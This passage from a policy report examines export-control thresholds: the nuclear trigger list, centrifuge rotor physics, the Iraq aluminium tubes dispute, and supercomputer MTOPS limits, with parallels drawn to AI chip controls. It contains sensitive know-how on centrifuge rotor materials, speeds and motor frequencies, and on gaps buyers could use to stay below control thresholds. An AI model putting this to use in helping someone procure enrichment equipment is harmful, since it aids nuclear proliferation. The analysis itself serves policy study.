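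The boundary settles many cases without any measurement. The list includes steam generators for the primary circuit, because the coolant flows through them, but not heat exchangers for the emergency cooling system. The entry for coolant pumps also uses an industry standard, covering any pump certified to the nuclear Class 1 section of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code.

Other types of plant have similar boundaries. A reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, includes the equipment that normally touches and directly controls the fuel and the main process liquids. Contact with nuclear material is a useful test because equipment that touches it often needs an unusual design. For example, a tank for plutonium solution may be no more than 175 mm across, so that enough neutrons escape through its sides to prevent a chain reaction.

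Yet a physical requirement like this does not always produce a reliable entry. The 1990 list, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990), defined the vessels for dissolving used fuel as "critically safe tanks", such as narrow or flat ones. The present version drops this condition and explains that the operator can work with small batches instead. A builder could have avoided the old entry by using an ordinary tank and dissolving less fuel at a time.

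The Zangger Committee had completed ten rounds of clarification to the annex by 2015, according to its working paper from that year (Zangger Committee, 2015). The 1984 round added detail on centrifuges after a decade of technical progress. The largest expansion of the enrichment section came in 1994, when members added detailed equipment lists for several other enrichment methods, including electromagnetic separation. The 1990 list had no entry for that method, although Iraq was secretly working on it at the time.

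A comparison of the 1990 and 2025 lists shows how the limits have moved:

| Entry | 1990 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reactors | Excluded if designed to make no more than 100 g of plutonium a year | All fission reactors |
| Primary coolant pumps | For liquid metal only | For water, gas or liquid metal |
| Zirconium tubes for fuel | Over 500 kg in 12 months | Over 10 kg |
| Nuclear-grade graphite | Over 30 tonnes per country in 12 months | Over 1 kg, if for reactor use |
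| Centrifuge rotor diameter | 75 to 400 mm | 75 to 650 mm |
| Maraging steel for rotors | At least 2.05 GPa | At least 1.95 GPa |
| Centrifuge motor stators | 600 to 2,000 Hz | 600 Hz or more |

The old plutonium figure was the list's closest equivalent to the missile regime's range and payload thresholds. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a reactor at the limit would have taken 80 years to make that much. The Committee later dropped this exemption, and the entry now covers every reactor that can sustain a controlled fission chain reaction.

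The graphite entry changed in a different way. A 30-tonne limit exempts small sales, but a buyer can stay below it by splitting an order among several suppliers. The 1 kg limit prevents this. It would also cover a great deal of harmless trade, but the entry excludes most of that by applying only to graphite for use in a reactor. Officials therefore now have to find out what the buyer intends to do with the graphite.

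### How strong a rotor has to be

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. A gas centrifuge increases that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, in a tall cylinder called a rotor. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 become more concentrated near the wall, and fixed tubes called scoops draw off two streams, one with slightly more uranium-235 than the other.

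The list describes a thin-walled cylinder that spins in a vacuum with a wall speed "of the order of 300 m/s or more". This speed is a description, not a strict limit, but it is the nearest equivalent to a system-level threshold for the centrifuge. One can work back from it to the cylinder's material.

The formula for the steel case of a rocket motor, in which stress equals pressure times radius divided by wall thickness, works here too. In a fast rotor the load comes almost entirely from the wall itself. A wall of density ρ and thickness t, moving at speed v around a circle of radius r, pushes outward with a pressure of ρtv²/r. Multiplying by r and dividing by t gives the stress:

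σ = ρv²

The highest possible wall speed is the square root of the material's strength-to-density ratio, regardless of the rotor's radius or wall thickness. A thicker wall has more metal to carry the load, but the load grows by the same proportion.

The list names three kinds of rotor material. The table assumes typical densities for the two metals. Its last column uses the result from centrifuge theory that the maximum separating capacity of a machine of a given length rises with the fourth power of wall speed.

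| Material | Limit on the list | Density assumed | Highest wall speed | Theoretical capacity compared with 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium alloy | 0.46 GPa | 2,800 kg/m³ | 405 m/s | 3.3 times |
| Maraging steel | 1.95 GPa | 8,000 kg/m³ | 494 m/s | 7.3 times |
| Fibre for composites | 76,200 m | Not needed | 865 m/s | 69 times |

The fibre limit is in metres because the drafters divided strength by weight per cubic metre. The result, about 76 km, is the length of the longest fibre that could hang from one end without breaking. Multiplying this length by the acceleration of gravity gives v², so the limit uses the property that matters. For metals, a strength figure is enough because density varies little among steels or among aluminium alloys.

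All three speeds are upper bounds, because a working rotor needs a safety margin and has to support its end caps. A composite tube also contains resin, which adds weight but little strength. Real machines gain less from extra speed than they would under the fourth-power rule.

The strength limits do not follow from the 300 m/s speed threshold. At that speed, the stress in a rotor is only 0.25 GPa for aluminium and 0.72 GPa for steel, and a fibre would need a specific strength of about 9,200 m. The listed limits are 1.8, 2.7 and 8.3 times as high. If the same safety margin had been applied to all three materials, these ratios would be similar. The drafters probably based the limits on the materials that centrifuge builders were known to use.

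This leaves some odd gaps. A steel with a strength of 1.3 GPa would let a rotor spin as fast as the weakest listed aluminium, but the only steel on the list is maraging steel of at least 1.95 GPa. A rotor made of a common aluminium alloy such as 6061, with a strength of about 0.31 GPa, could in theory reach roughly 340 m/s before it broke, which is enough to run at 300 m/s with a thin margin.

The entry for rotor tubes requires a tube to be "especially designed or prepared", to have certain dimensions and to consist of a listed material. The quoted phrase already excludes tubes made for other purposes, such as bicycle frames and drainpipes. The strength limits on the materials help officials recognise a rotor tube, but they also exclude a tube designed for a centrifuge and made from a weaker alloy. To control such a tube, a government would have to rely on its right to control unlisted items.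 The materials note has become slightly more open. Its list of the materials that centrifuge builders use followed the word "are" in 1990 and now follows "include".

### Motors and the 600 Hz limit

Wall speed also connects the rotor to its motor. In one turn, a point on the wall travels the circumference of the rotor, so:

wall speed = π × diameter × turns per second

The list covers motor stators, the fixed outer parts, if they run at 600 Hz or more and at 40 volt-amperes or more. In a motor with one pair of magnetic poles, the rotor turns once for each cycle of the current, so 600 Hz means 600 turns a second. At that rate, a centrifuge rotor must be about 159 mm across for its wall to move at 300 m/s.

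| Rotor diameter | Turns per second at 300 m/s | Turns per second at 494 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 75 mm | 1,270 | 2,100 |
| 159 mm | 600 | 990 |
| 262 mm | 360 | 600 |
| 400 mm | 240 | 390 |
| 650 mm | 150 | 240 |

The limit therefore suits narrow rotors. A steel rotor wider than 262 mm would burst before it reached 600 turns a second, so a motor with one pole pair could always drive it at a frequency below the limit. Even a rotor of the listed fibre could not reach that speed if it was 650 mm across. Motors with more pole pairs need a higher frequency for the same speed, so the entry would cover some motors for wide rotors, but a builder could choose a one-pair motor instead.

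The Committee raised the maximum rotor diameter from 400 to 650 mm but left the lower frequency limit of 600 Hz unchanged. Removing the old upper limit of 2,000 Hz closed a small gap in coverage, since a 75 mm steel rotor at its highest speed turns about 2,100 times a second. The drafters may have chosen 600 Hz because it is well above the 50 or 60 Hz mains current that most civilian motors run on. A limit of 150 Hz would cover the widest rotors but be much closer to common industrial drives.

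### Ordinary parts in large numbers

Many parts of a centrifuge do not spin. A housing holds the vacuum, a cup at the bottom holds a small steel pivot as it turns, and a grooved cylinder acts as a pump that keeps stray gas away from the rotor. The trigger list acknowledges that such parts "are not difficult to fabricate" and do not need unique materials. It includes them anyway because a centrifuge plant needs a great many, so the quantity can be an important sign of what the buyer intends.

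Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the measure engineers use for enrichment output. An early centrifuge that the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe built at the University of Virginia, with a wall speed of 350 m/s, produced about 0.43 units a year. A plant making enough for one bomb a year would need more than 11,000 of these machines, each with its own housing, pivot and stator.

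An order for six precision housings could be for almost anything, but an order for 11,000 identical ones, with ends parallel to within 0.05 degrees, has few innocent explanations. The list sets no quantity at which an order becomes suspicious, however, and a buyer can divide a large order among several suppliers or countries. Unless the governments involved share their records, each sees only a modest purchase.

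In this respect a training cluster is more like a centrifuge plant than a rocket, but a large order is weaker evidence of the buyer's purpose for chips than for centrifuge parts. Cloud companies buy chips by the thousand for ordinary business, while hardly any civilian buyer outside the enrichment industry needs thousands of centrifuge housings.

The trigger list also addresses combinations of ordinary parts. According to its section on heavy-water plants, items that are not individually "especially designed or prepared" can form a system that is. One example is the distillation equipment that brings heavy water up to reactor grade. The same reasoning could apply to a cluster built from unlisted chips, but it only helps if somebody sells the cluster as a system or officials can see all the separate purchases.

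A civilian purpose does not always exempt a machine either. Some companies use centrifuges to separate isotopes of elements other than uranium for hospitals and laboratories, and the list applies the same controls to centrifuge plants for this work.

### The revision of November 2025

The latest changes came in a letter dated 13 November 2025 on behalf of 39 governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine. The changes concern heavy water and show how members still interpret the treaty's phrase half a century later.

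The Committee deleted the entry for infrared absorption analysers, which measure the composition of a substance by the infrared light it absorbs. Heavy-water plants use them, but that was not enough to keep them on the list because, according to the letter, they are not especially designed or prepared for heavy-water production. The new text dates the deletion to 28 November 2023, perhaps because the Nuclear Suppliers Group had already dropped the item by then.

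Members also added three production processes to the two that the list already described. All three use a catalyst to exchange hydrogen isotopes between water and hydrogen gas. Two are practical only as part of a large plant that makes hydrogen for other purposes, while the third could run on its own at any scale. Engineers first demonstrated the processes in the early 2000s, about two decades before members added them to the list.

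The new processes are hard to control through their equipment because nearly all of it resembles the equipment in an ordinary chemical plant. The exception is the catalyst, which contains platinum, repels water and has proved difficult to make in quantity at a reasonable cost, so the drafters wrote a new entry for columns packed with it. They looked for the one component without a civilian substitute rather than calculating how well each part must perform.

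The third change limits the control of heavy water and deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen it contains, to exports for reactor use. The 1990 entry already said "for use in a nuclear reactor", so the new note mostly confirms what the entry meant. Sales of up to 200 kg of deuterium to one country in a calendar year are also exempt. That is about a tonne of heavy water, less than a typical heavy-water reactor holds.

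### Kemp's objection

A control list can only affect what crosses a border. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former science adviser to the US State Department, argues that this is no longer enough for simple centrifuges. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) concludes that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. The rotor calculation gives this some support, since a rotor made of an alloy too weak for the list could, in principle, reach 300 m/s.

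Governments tried to restrict centrifuges long before there was a trigger list. In 1954 the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling some to Brazil (National Security Archive, 2015), although these machines would have needed many years to produce enough material for a bomb. American experts soon doubted that such efforts could succeed for long. A Union Carbide study for the Atomic Energy Commission found that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build (National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, 2012).

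According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In this account, the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only "a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins gives slightly different totals, with 13 of 20 states building enrichment facilities without outside help.

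Kemp attributes this to growth in most countries' industrial skills, while the technology needed for a weapon has not changed. A fixed threshold for AI training would have the same problem. The chips needed to perform 10^26 operations in a given time would not get harder to make, but more countries may learn to make them. Only a threshold that rose with the frontier would avoid this, but it would permit what it had earlier restricted.

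There is also historical evidence in favor of controls. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* traces the technology's spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A presentation titled *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* goes further, stating that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and depended on foreign procurement. If so, controls could still hinder some of the governments that cause most concern, even if Italy or Sweden could do without imports.

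This does not refute Kemp, because a government may buy parts abroad simply to save time. We cannot tell from Pakistan's purchases whether its engineers would eventually have built a slower machine without them. But the claim that nearly any state could succeed is partly an extrapolation, because the countries that succeeded alone were not a random sample and running a research programme takes skill. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because they lacked this skill, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

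Kemp does not want to abolish the controls, which still restrict faster centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Jenkins, who broadly agrees with Kemp, adds that the controls force a country to develop the technology itself and spend time solving the problems that arise. Speed matters because, by the fourth-power rule, a builder limited to 300 m/s instead of 494 m/s could need up to seven times as many centrifuges of the same length, which means a larger building, more electricity and more chances for someone to notice.

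## Iraq's aluminium tubes, 2001 to 2003

In 2001 Western intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. The tubes met the Nuclear Suppliers Group's thresholds for material that could be made into centrifuge rotors. They were also exactly the right size for an artillery rocket that Iraq had been trying to make since the 1980s. US agencies argued for two years about which use Iraq intended, and the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges became a large part of the public case for the invasion of March 2003.

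### The order

David Albright, who had worked with UN nuclear inspectors in Iraq, traced the purchase by interviewing the traders. According to his *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003), Iraq's military procurement organisation ordered the tubes in 2000 through a Baghdad trader, at about $15 each. The trader used a company in Jordan, which found an Australian supplier linked to a Chinese mill. The mill shipped about 2,000 tubes in May 2001, and Jordan seized them on arrival. A second Baghdad company then took over the order and sought 114,000 tubes, but never obtained any.

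Each tube was 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with a wall 3.3 mm thick. The alloy was 7075-T6, where T6 means it was hardened by heat treatment. Iraq also wanted the tubes anodised, or given a protective layer of oxide.

### The entry and the UN restrictions

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers aluminium alloys that are "capable of" a tensile strength of at least 460 MPa at 20°C and come as tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 mm in outside diameter. The IAEA published this version of the list as *INFCIRC/254/Rev. 4/Part 2* in 2000, the year before the seizure. "Capable of" includes the alloy's strength before or after heat treatment, so a seller cannot avoid the entry by shipping soft tubes for the buyer to harden.

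Both figures match the trigger list's limits for an aluminium rotor, but the dual-use entry does not require the tube to be "especially designed or prepared" for a centrifuge. An official can therefore apply the entry by measuring the tube and checking its test certificate.

Iraq's tubes met both conditions. The alloy typically has a strength of about 570 MPa, and the diameter was 6 mm over the limit. The supplier had first sent samples 70 mm across, the standard size for comparable American and Canadian rockets, but the buyer insisted on 81 mm. A 70 mm tube of the same alloy would have fallen outside the entry, even though one of Gernot Zippe's early centrifuge rotors was 70 mm wide. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) kept the same strength and diameter thresholds.

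Iraq faced stricter rules than other buyers. According to Albright, UN Security Council resolutions allowed it to import such tubing only through the UN, for permitted uses and with inspectors monitoring it. A book passage defending the CIA, published on National Review's website, states that Iraq could not acquire the tubes for any purpose. The difference did not matter for this order, because Iraq had bypassed the UN and because a separate embargo covered parts for rockets.

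### Two readings of the same tube

On 10 April 2001 the CIA assessed that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department, whose laboratories had developed American centrifuges, replied the next day that the tubes were more likely meant for a conventional weapon. By 9 May its analysts had found that Iraq had bought similar tubes before, for an 81 mm rocket. The Defense Intelligence Agency later agreed with the CIA, while the IAEA and the State Department's intelligence bureau came to favour the rocket explanation.

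All of them agreed that Iraq could, in principle, turn the tubes into rotors. Rotors and rocket motor cases both need a metal that is strong for its weight, so a strength limit chosen for rotors will also cover good rocket tubes. To tell the two uses apart, analysts had to look at features the entry does not mention.

| | Material | Outer diameter | Wall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought, 2000 to 2002 | 7075-T6 aluminium | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
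| Tubes Iraq bought in the 1980s for rockets | 7075-T6 aluminium | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm, cut to 868 mm |
| Italian Medusa rocket | 7075-T6 aluminium | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 868 mm |
| US Mark 66 rocket motor | 7075-T6 aluminium | 70 mm | 1.8 mm | 916 mm |
| Closest Zippe rotor | 2000-series aluminium | 76 mm | 1 mm | 332 mm |
| A Beams rotor | Duralumin, an older alloy | 76 mm | 3.2 mm | About 900 mm |
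| Iraq's carbon-fibre rotor, tested in 1990 | Carbon fibre | About 148 mm | 1 mm | 614 mm |

### Dimensions

The CIA pointed out that the tubes' inner diameter, 74.4 mm, was close to the 74.2 mm of a rotor that Zippe had described in a public report. Their length and wall thickness resembled those of an older centrifuge designed by the American physicist Jesse Beams. But these were two different machines, and the CIA's analysts could not say which one they expected Iraq to build. Iraq had tried a Beams-type centrifuge in the late 1980s and dropped it before putting any uranium gas into it.

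The wall of Zippe's rotor was less than a third as thick as the walls of Iraq's tubes. The extra metal would have made a rotor heavier and harder to balance without letting it spin any faster. To copy Zippe's design, Iraq would have had to cut each tube into shorter pieces and machine away about 70% of the metal. The CIA's leading advocate of the view that the tubes were for centrifuges at first assumed that they would need little work beyond shortening. Albright reports that this analyst switched to a design with a 1 mm wall after Energy Department specialists noticed that the calculation of the rotor's mass had left out the end caps and an internal baffle.

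The tubes were also narrow, little more than half the diameter of the carbon-fibre rotor that Iraq had already run. Some specialists thought such a narrow centrifuge would leak uranium gas. The CIA estimated that Iraq would need 25,000 centrifuges for two bombs a year. Albright used a theoretical analysis by E. von Halle, a retired enrichment expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to calculate that a gas loss of 0.1% would raise this number to about 43,000.

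The CIA had some of the tubes spun. The first reported test reached 60,000 revolutions a minute, a wall speed of about 250 m/s, below the roughly 300 m/s in the trigger list's description of a rotor. In a later series of 31 tests, only one sample ran at 90,000 revolutions a minute without visible deformation, and that run lasted 65 minutes. Three others deformed at speeds between 95,000 and 100,100 revolutions a minute. The Energy Department wanted a margin of about 20% above the operating speed, because a centrifuge has to run for years.

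All this showed that the tubes would make poor rotors, but Iraq could still have bought them for that purpose. The evidence that they were for rockets was stronger, because they matched the rocket in every dimension. Iraq had bought more than 100,000 Medusa rockets from Italy in 1985 and then set out to copy them, importing 160,000 tubes to do so. When the CIA briefed the IAEA in January 2003, its comparison table included the Beams and Zippe centrifuges but left out the rocket, although, according to Albright, the analyst had the rocket's figures. Anyone who saw only that table would have found several partial matches with a centrifuge and no better explanation.

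### Tolerances and coating

A tolerance is the amount by which a finished part may differ from its drawing. The CIA came to rely heavily on the argument that Iraq's tolerances were too tight for a rocket. In Iraqi drawings from 1997, the outer diameter could vary by 0.2 mm in either direction. After 2000, it could be up to 0.1 mm too small but could not be too large. A finished tube weighed about 1.8 kg, and the permitted variation in its mass fell from 150 g to 30 g in either direction. US rocket engineers agreed that the tolerances were stricter than necessary but considered the tubes perfectly usable. In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council that the precision far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets.

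The specified tolerance was still too loose for a rotor. The Energy Department would have expected around 0.01 mm if Iraq meant to use the tubes as delivered. If Iraq meant to machine them first, it had no reason to pay for a precise surface that it would then cut away.

IAEA inspectors learned from Iraq's files that a committee had tightened the specifications in 2000 to make the rocket more accurate. The engineer responsible also wanted to stop rockets from sticking in the launcher, because one had stuck during a test and then exploded. The inspectors found five versions of the order and matched changes in the tolerances to official approvals. The Iraqis were copying a weapon without its original drawings, and engineers in that position often specify more precision than they need. US Navy researchers had also considered tighter tolerances to reduce the scatter of a 70 mm rocket, but they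 chose to make it spin faster instead.

Analysts also disagreed about why the tubes were anodised. CIA analysts suspected that the coating was meant to protect rotors from uranium hexafluoride, and they cited intelligence that Iraqi officials thought anodising was necessary. But bare aluminium resists the gas, and machining would have removed the coating. A simpler explanation was that the coating protected rockets from corrosion. Iraq had stored its earlier, uncoated tubes outdoors, and so many corroded that Iraq salvaged fewer than 20,000 of the 160,000.

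### Quantity, missing parts and false descriptions

The size of the order was ambiguous evidence of what the tubes were for. The 60,000 tubes, each cut in two, would have made 120,000 short rotors, almost five times as many as the CIA thought Iraq needed for two bombs a year. The CIA replied that Iraq habitually ordered more than it needed so that it could reject bad pieces. If used for rockets, the tubes would have lasted about six years at Iraq's production rate of roughly 10,000 a year.

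The absence of orders for other centrifuge parts was more informative. A plant with 25,000 centrifuges would also need 25,000 outer casings, 50,000 bearings and 50,000 end caps, and no agency had detected Iraq trying to buy them in such numbers. Iraq may have hidden those purchases better, but it had made little effort to hide its attempts to buy the tubes. Its traders faxed the exact dimensions to foreign companies, and one advertised for bidders on an aluminium industry website.

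The traders lied about the destination. The Jordanian company told its supplier that the tubes were for car pulleys and flanges. The passage on National Review's site mentions another story, about racing-car parts for Lebanon. These false descriptions suggest that Iraq expected a refusal, which it had reason to expect whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges.

### What the investigations concluded

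In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate. Most judged that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, but the Energy and State Departments dissented. Albright criticises the procedure because each agency had one vote, and agencies without centrifuge expertise outnumbered those with it.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that December and could then check the rocket explanation on site. They found a working production line and about 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq intended to use the tubes for anything except rockets.

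According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available to the agencies had pointed to a conventional rocket programme. The committee also found that the CIA had wrongly claimed that the tubes' dimensions matched those of Zippe's centrifuge.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons after the invasion, reached a similar conclusion the same year. It judged that rocket production best explained Iraq's interest in the tubes, and it found no programme to develop an 81 mm rotor. Some of the evidence did not fit this explanation. In late 2002 Iraq had made its own tubes to looser tolerances and successfully flown rockets built from them, yet it kept looking abroad for more precise ones. The group blamed bureaucratic momentum and fear of senior officials, and it considered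 the inconsistencies too weak to show a nuclear purpose. It also found that Iraq already had 500 tonnes of 7075 aluminium in shafts 120 mm thick, from which it could have made wider tubes if it had wanted aluminium rotors.

### A sound control and a wrong inference

The control-list entry gave officials good reason to examine the order. The tubes were strong and wide enough for a centrifuge rotor, and Iraq had run a secret centrifuge programme before 1991. But officials could not tell from strength and diameter alone what Iraq intended. They also needed design details, such as wall thickness and coating, and above all a record of Iraq's earlier purchases, which the IAEA had from its inspections in the 1990s.

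Design details would probably help less with AI chips, because the same chip can train a frontier model or run an ordinary cloud service. Officials would have to rely more on what they knew about the buyer.

Stopping the tubes was justified under either reading, because officials had to show only that the goods fell under the restrictions and that Iraq had not met the conditions for importing them. The US government needed much better evidence to use the centrifuge claim as it did. According to Albright, it told China it was prepared to use military force to stop the shipment, and it later used the tubes to argue for war.

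The seizure probably did little to keep Iraq from getting a nuclear bomb. One Energy Department analyst thought the tubes so unsuitable for centrifuges that, if Iraq really planned to use them that way, "we should just give them the tubes". The seizure did more to hinder Iraq's rocket programme, which lost about ten weeks' supply of tubes.

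## Export limits on supercomputers since the 1990s

Governments have limited exports of computers based on their speed since the 1980s. In 1995 three researchers tried to derive the limit from the military work that fast computers make possible. Their attempt is the closest precedent for deriving a chip limit from a training threshold.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. The fastest computers came from the United States and Japan, and in 1984 the two countries began jointly controlling exports of about ten named models. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that manufacturers came to see decisions under the arrangement's unpublished terms as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of models with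 a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which any exporter could check.

### How MTOPS worked

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. It is the unit of composite theoretical performance, a measure that CoCom adopted in 1990. To rate a machine, an engineer took the peak speed of each processor and multiplied it by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each number it handles:

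word-length factor = 1/3 + bits ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds of one, and a 16-bit operation as half. If the processors shared memory, the first counted in full and each additional one counted as three quarters. Ten shared-memory processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each therefore had a combined rating of 7,750 MTOPS.

CoCom's members wanted a measure that did not depend on software, so that officials could rate a machine from its specification alone. But two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in what they could do, because the measure ignored memory size and gave little weight to the links between processors. When NASA researchers moved a set of test programs to workstations, slightly over half the programs were too big to run on any of the workstations.

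### The two bounds

The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, and within a year the US government was reviewing it again. Goodman and colleagues, whose study the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored, started from three premises, all of which must be true for the control to have a point: some important security work needs a fast computer, some hostile country is able to do that work, and governments can keep that country from getting the computer.

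The lower bound in their method is the speed of the most powerful computer that governments can no longer control. They judged whether a machine could be controlled mainly by its size, the number in use, its lowest price, whether dealers resell it and how easily the owner can add processors. Companies' estimates of how many units they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. One Silicon Graphics computer cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18, so a buyer could import the small version and expand it later. The researchers assumed that such machines become uncontrollable about two years after they go on sale, which gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

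AI servers would meet only some of these criteria. They are heavy, need a lot of power and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, which makes them easier to control than workstations. But manufacturers sell far more than several thousand of them, partly through resellers.

The upper bound comes from the computing needs of security applications. Goodman and colleagues asked engineers for the least powerful computer that could do their work, then looked for the applications just above the lower bound. If the limit were higher than those applications require, buyers could freely import the machines to run them. A workable limit exists only if there is a gap between the two bounds. There was a gap in 1995 because a group of research and design applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations at about 10,000.

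### What the applications needed

The researchers had about three months. They used Defense Department data on some 700 applications, but the data mostly recorded the computers in use, from which they could infer little about the minimum needed. To find the minimum, they had to interview the engineers, which they had time to do for only a small fraction of the applications.

| Application | Computer used or planned (MTOPS) | Estimated minimum (MTOPS) |
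|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft design | 189 | 0.8 |
| F-22 fighter design | 958 | Probably 189 |
| Candidate design for a later strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Shipboard infrared detection of cruise missiles | About 13,000 | About 7,400 |
| Sonar modelling of the seabed in shallow water | Typically 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 |
| Military weather forecasts at 45 km resolution | 10,625 | Just over 10,000 |
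| Modelling of turbulent flow around submarines | 21,125 | 21,125 |

A limit based on the computer that designed the F-117A would have been more than 200 times too high to stop another country from repeating the work. More than two thirds of the research and design applications with usable data could run below the lower bound.

These included the two traditional reasons for the controls, nuclear weapons design and code-breaking. Engineers designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators, and Goodman and colleagues wrote that the belief in a need for enormous computing power "is not and never was true". More advanced designs needed at least 1,500 MTOPS, which was already below the lower bound, but they also needed data from nuclear tests, which no computer could replace. Code-breaking by trying every possible key is easy to split among many small computers, each searching its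 own share.

Many of the minimum figures also depended on a deadline. One submarine project needed at least 2,000 runs of 10 to 20 hours each on a 21,125 MTOPS Cray, or 2.3 to 4.6 years of continuous computing. At the same efficiency, a 7,000 MTOPS machine would take 7 to 14 years. Three such machines could finish in the original time if each had enough memory and no run depended on the result of another. A limit on a single machine's speed therefore depends on assumptions about how long the buyer will wait and how many machines it can get. Similarly, completing an AI training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days requires four times the throughput needed to complete it in 360 days.

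### A limit that followed the market

Goodman and colleagues expected the gap to close soon. They forecast that the lower bound would reach about 7,600 MTOPS in 1997, exceeding what the first group of applications needed, and would pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade, exceeding what the second group needed. They recommended a new review at least once a year.

In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers and set a separate limit for each. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Its limit for civilian buyers was 7,000 MTOPS, at the top of the 1995 gap. The government relied on the study for this decision, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress (GAO (1998) summarised the study as finding control below 7,000 MTOPS too expensive). Later increases came quickly:

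| Date announced or in force | Limit in MTOPS | Who it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers as defined with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers as defined with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
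| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The limit doubled about ten times in under eleven years. Military buyers in tier 3 countries had a lower limit than civilian buyers until August 2000, when the government dropped the distinction.

A 1998 follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer found that controls were still viable but much weaker. In announcing it, the U.S. Department of Commerce pointed to cheaper processors, better links between them and the ability to combine smaller systems to work on one large problem.

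### The GAO's findings

By 2000, ordinary computers wired together could outperform the machines that needed an export licence. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) cites clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said people in China and India had the skills to build clusters. They added that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

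The GAO also found that the government set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because industry expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. Officials had in effect kept the lower bound and dropped the upper one.

The law required the President to address every potential military use of computers up to the new limit and to assess the effect on national security. The report of August 2000 mentioned 22 uses, although the 1998 study had listed 172, of which 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. The new limit did not necessarily end control over those 47 uses, because the programs might also have worked on slower computers, but the government had not checked. Defense Department officials told the GAO that they lacked the resources for their own review and had taken their information from the 1998 study. The government had given few answers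 when asked, for that study, which countries could make productive use of such computers.

The advisers the GAO consulted had no good substitute for MTOPS. Counting processors would be simpler, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was. A benchmark score would change with the operating system. Some experts proposed requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to enter the published ranking of the world's 500 most powerful. Such a limit would rise automatically as the technology improved, but it would miss clusters assembled after delivery.

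The next increase also rested on a forecast. According to IT World Canada, the GAO later found that the Bush administration had relied too heavily on information from industry. The administration had expected computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to be widely available, but only one of the ten companies in the GAO's survey had one.

### Adjusted peak performance

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the international list also uses:

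APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak number of additions and multiplications, in trillions per second, that a processor can perform on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, as the Crays did, and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The lower weight favours ordinary processors, which manufacturers sell in large numbers and which are harder to control.

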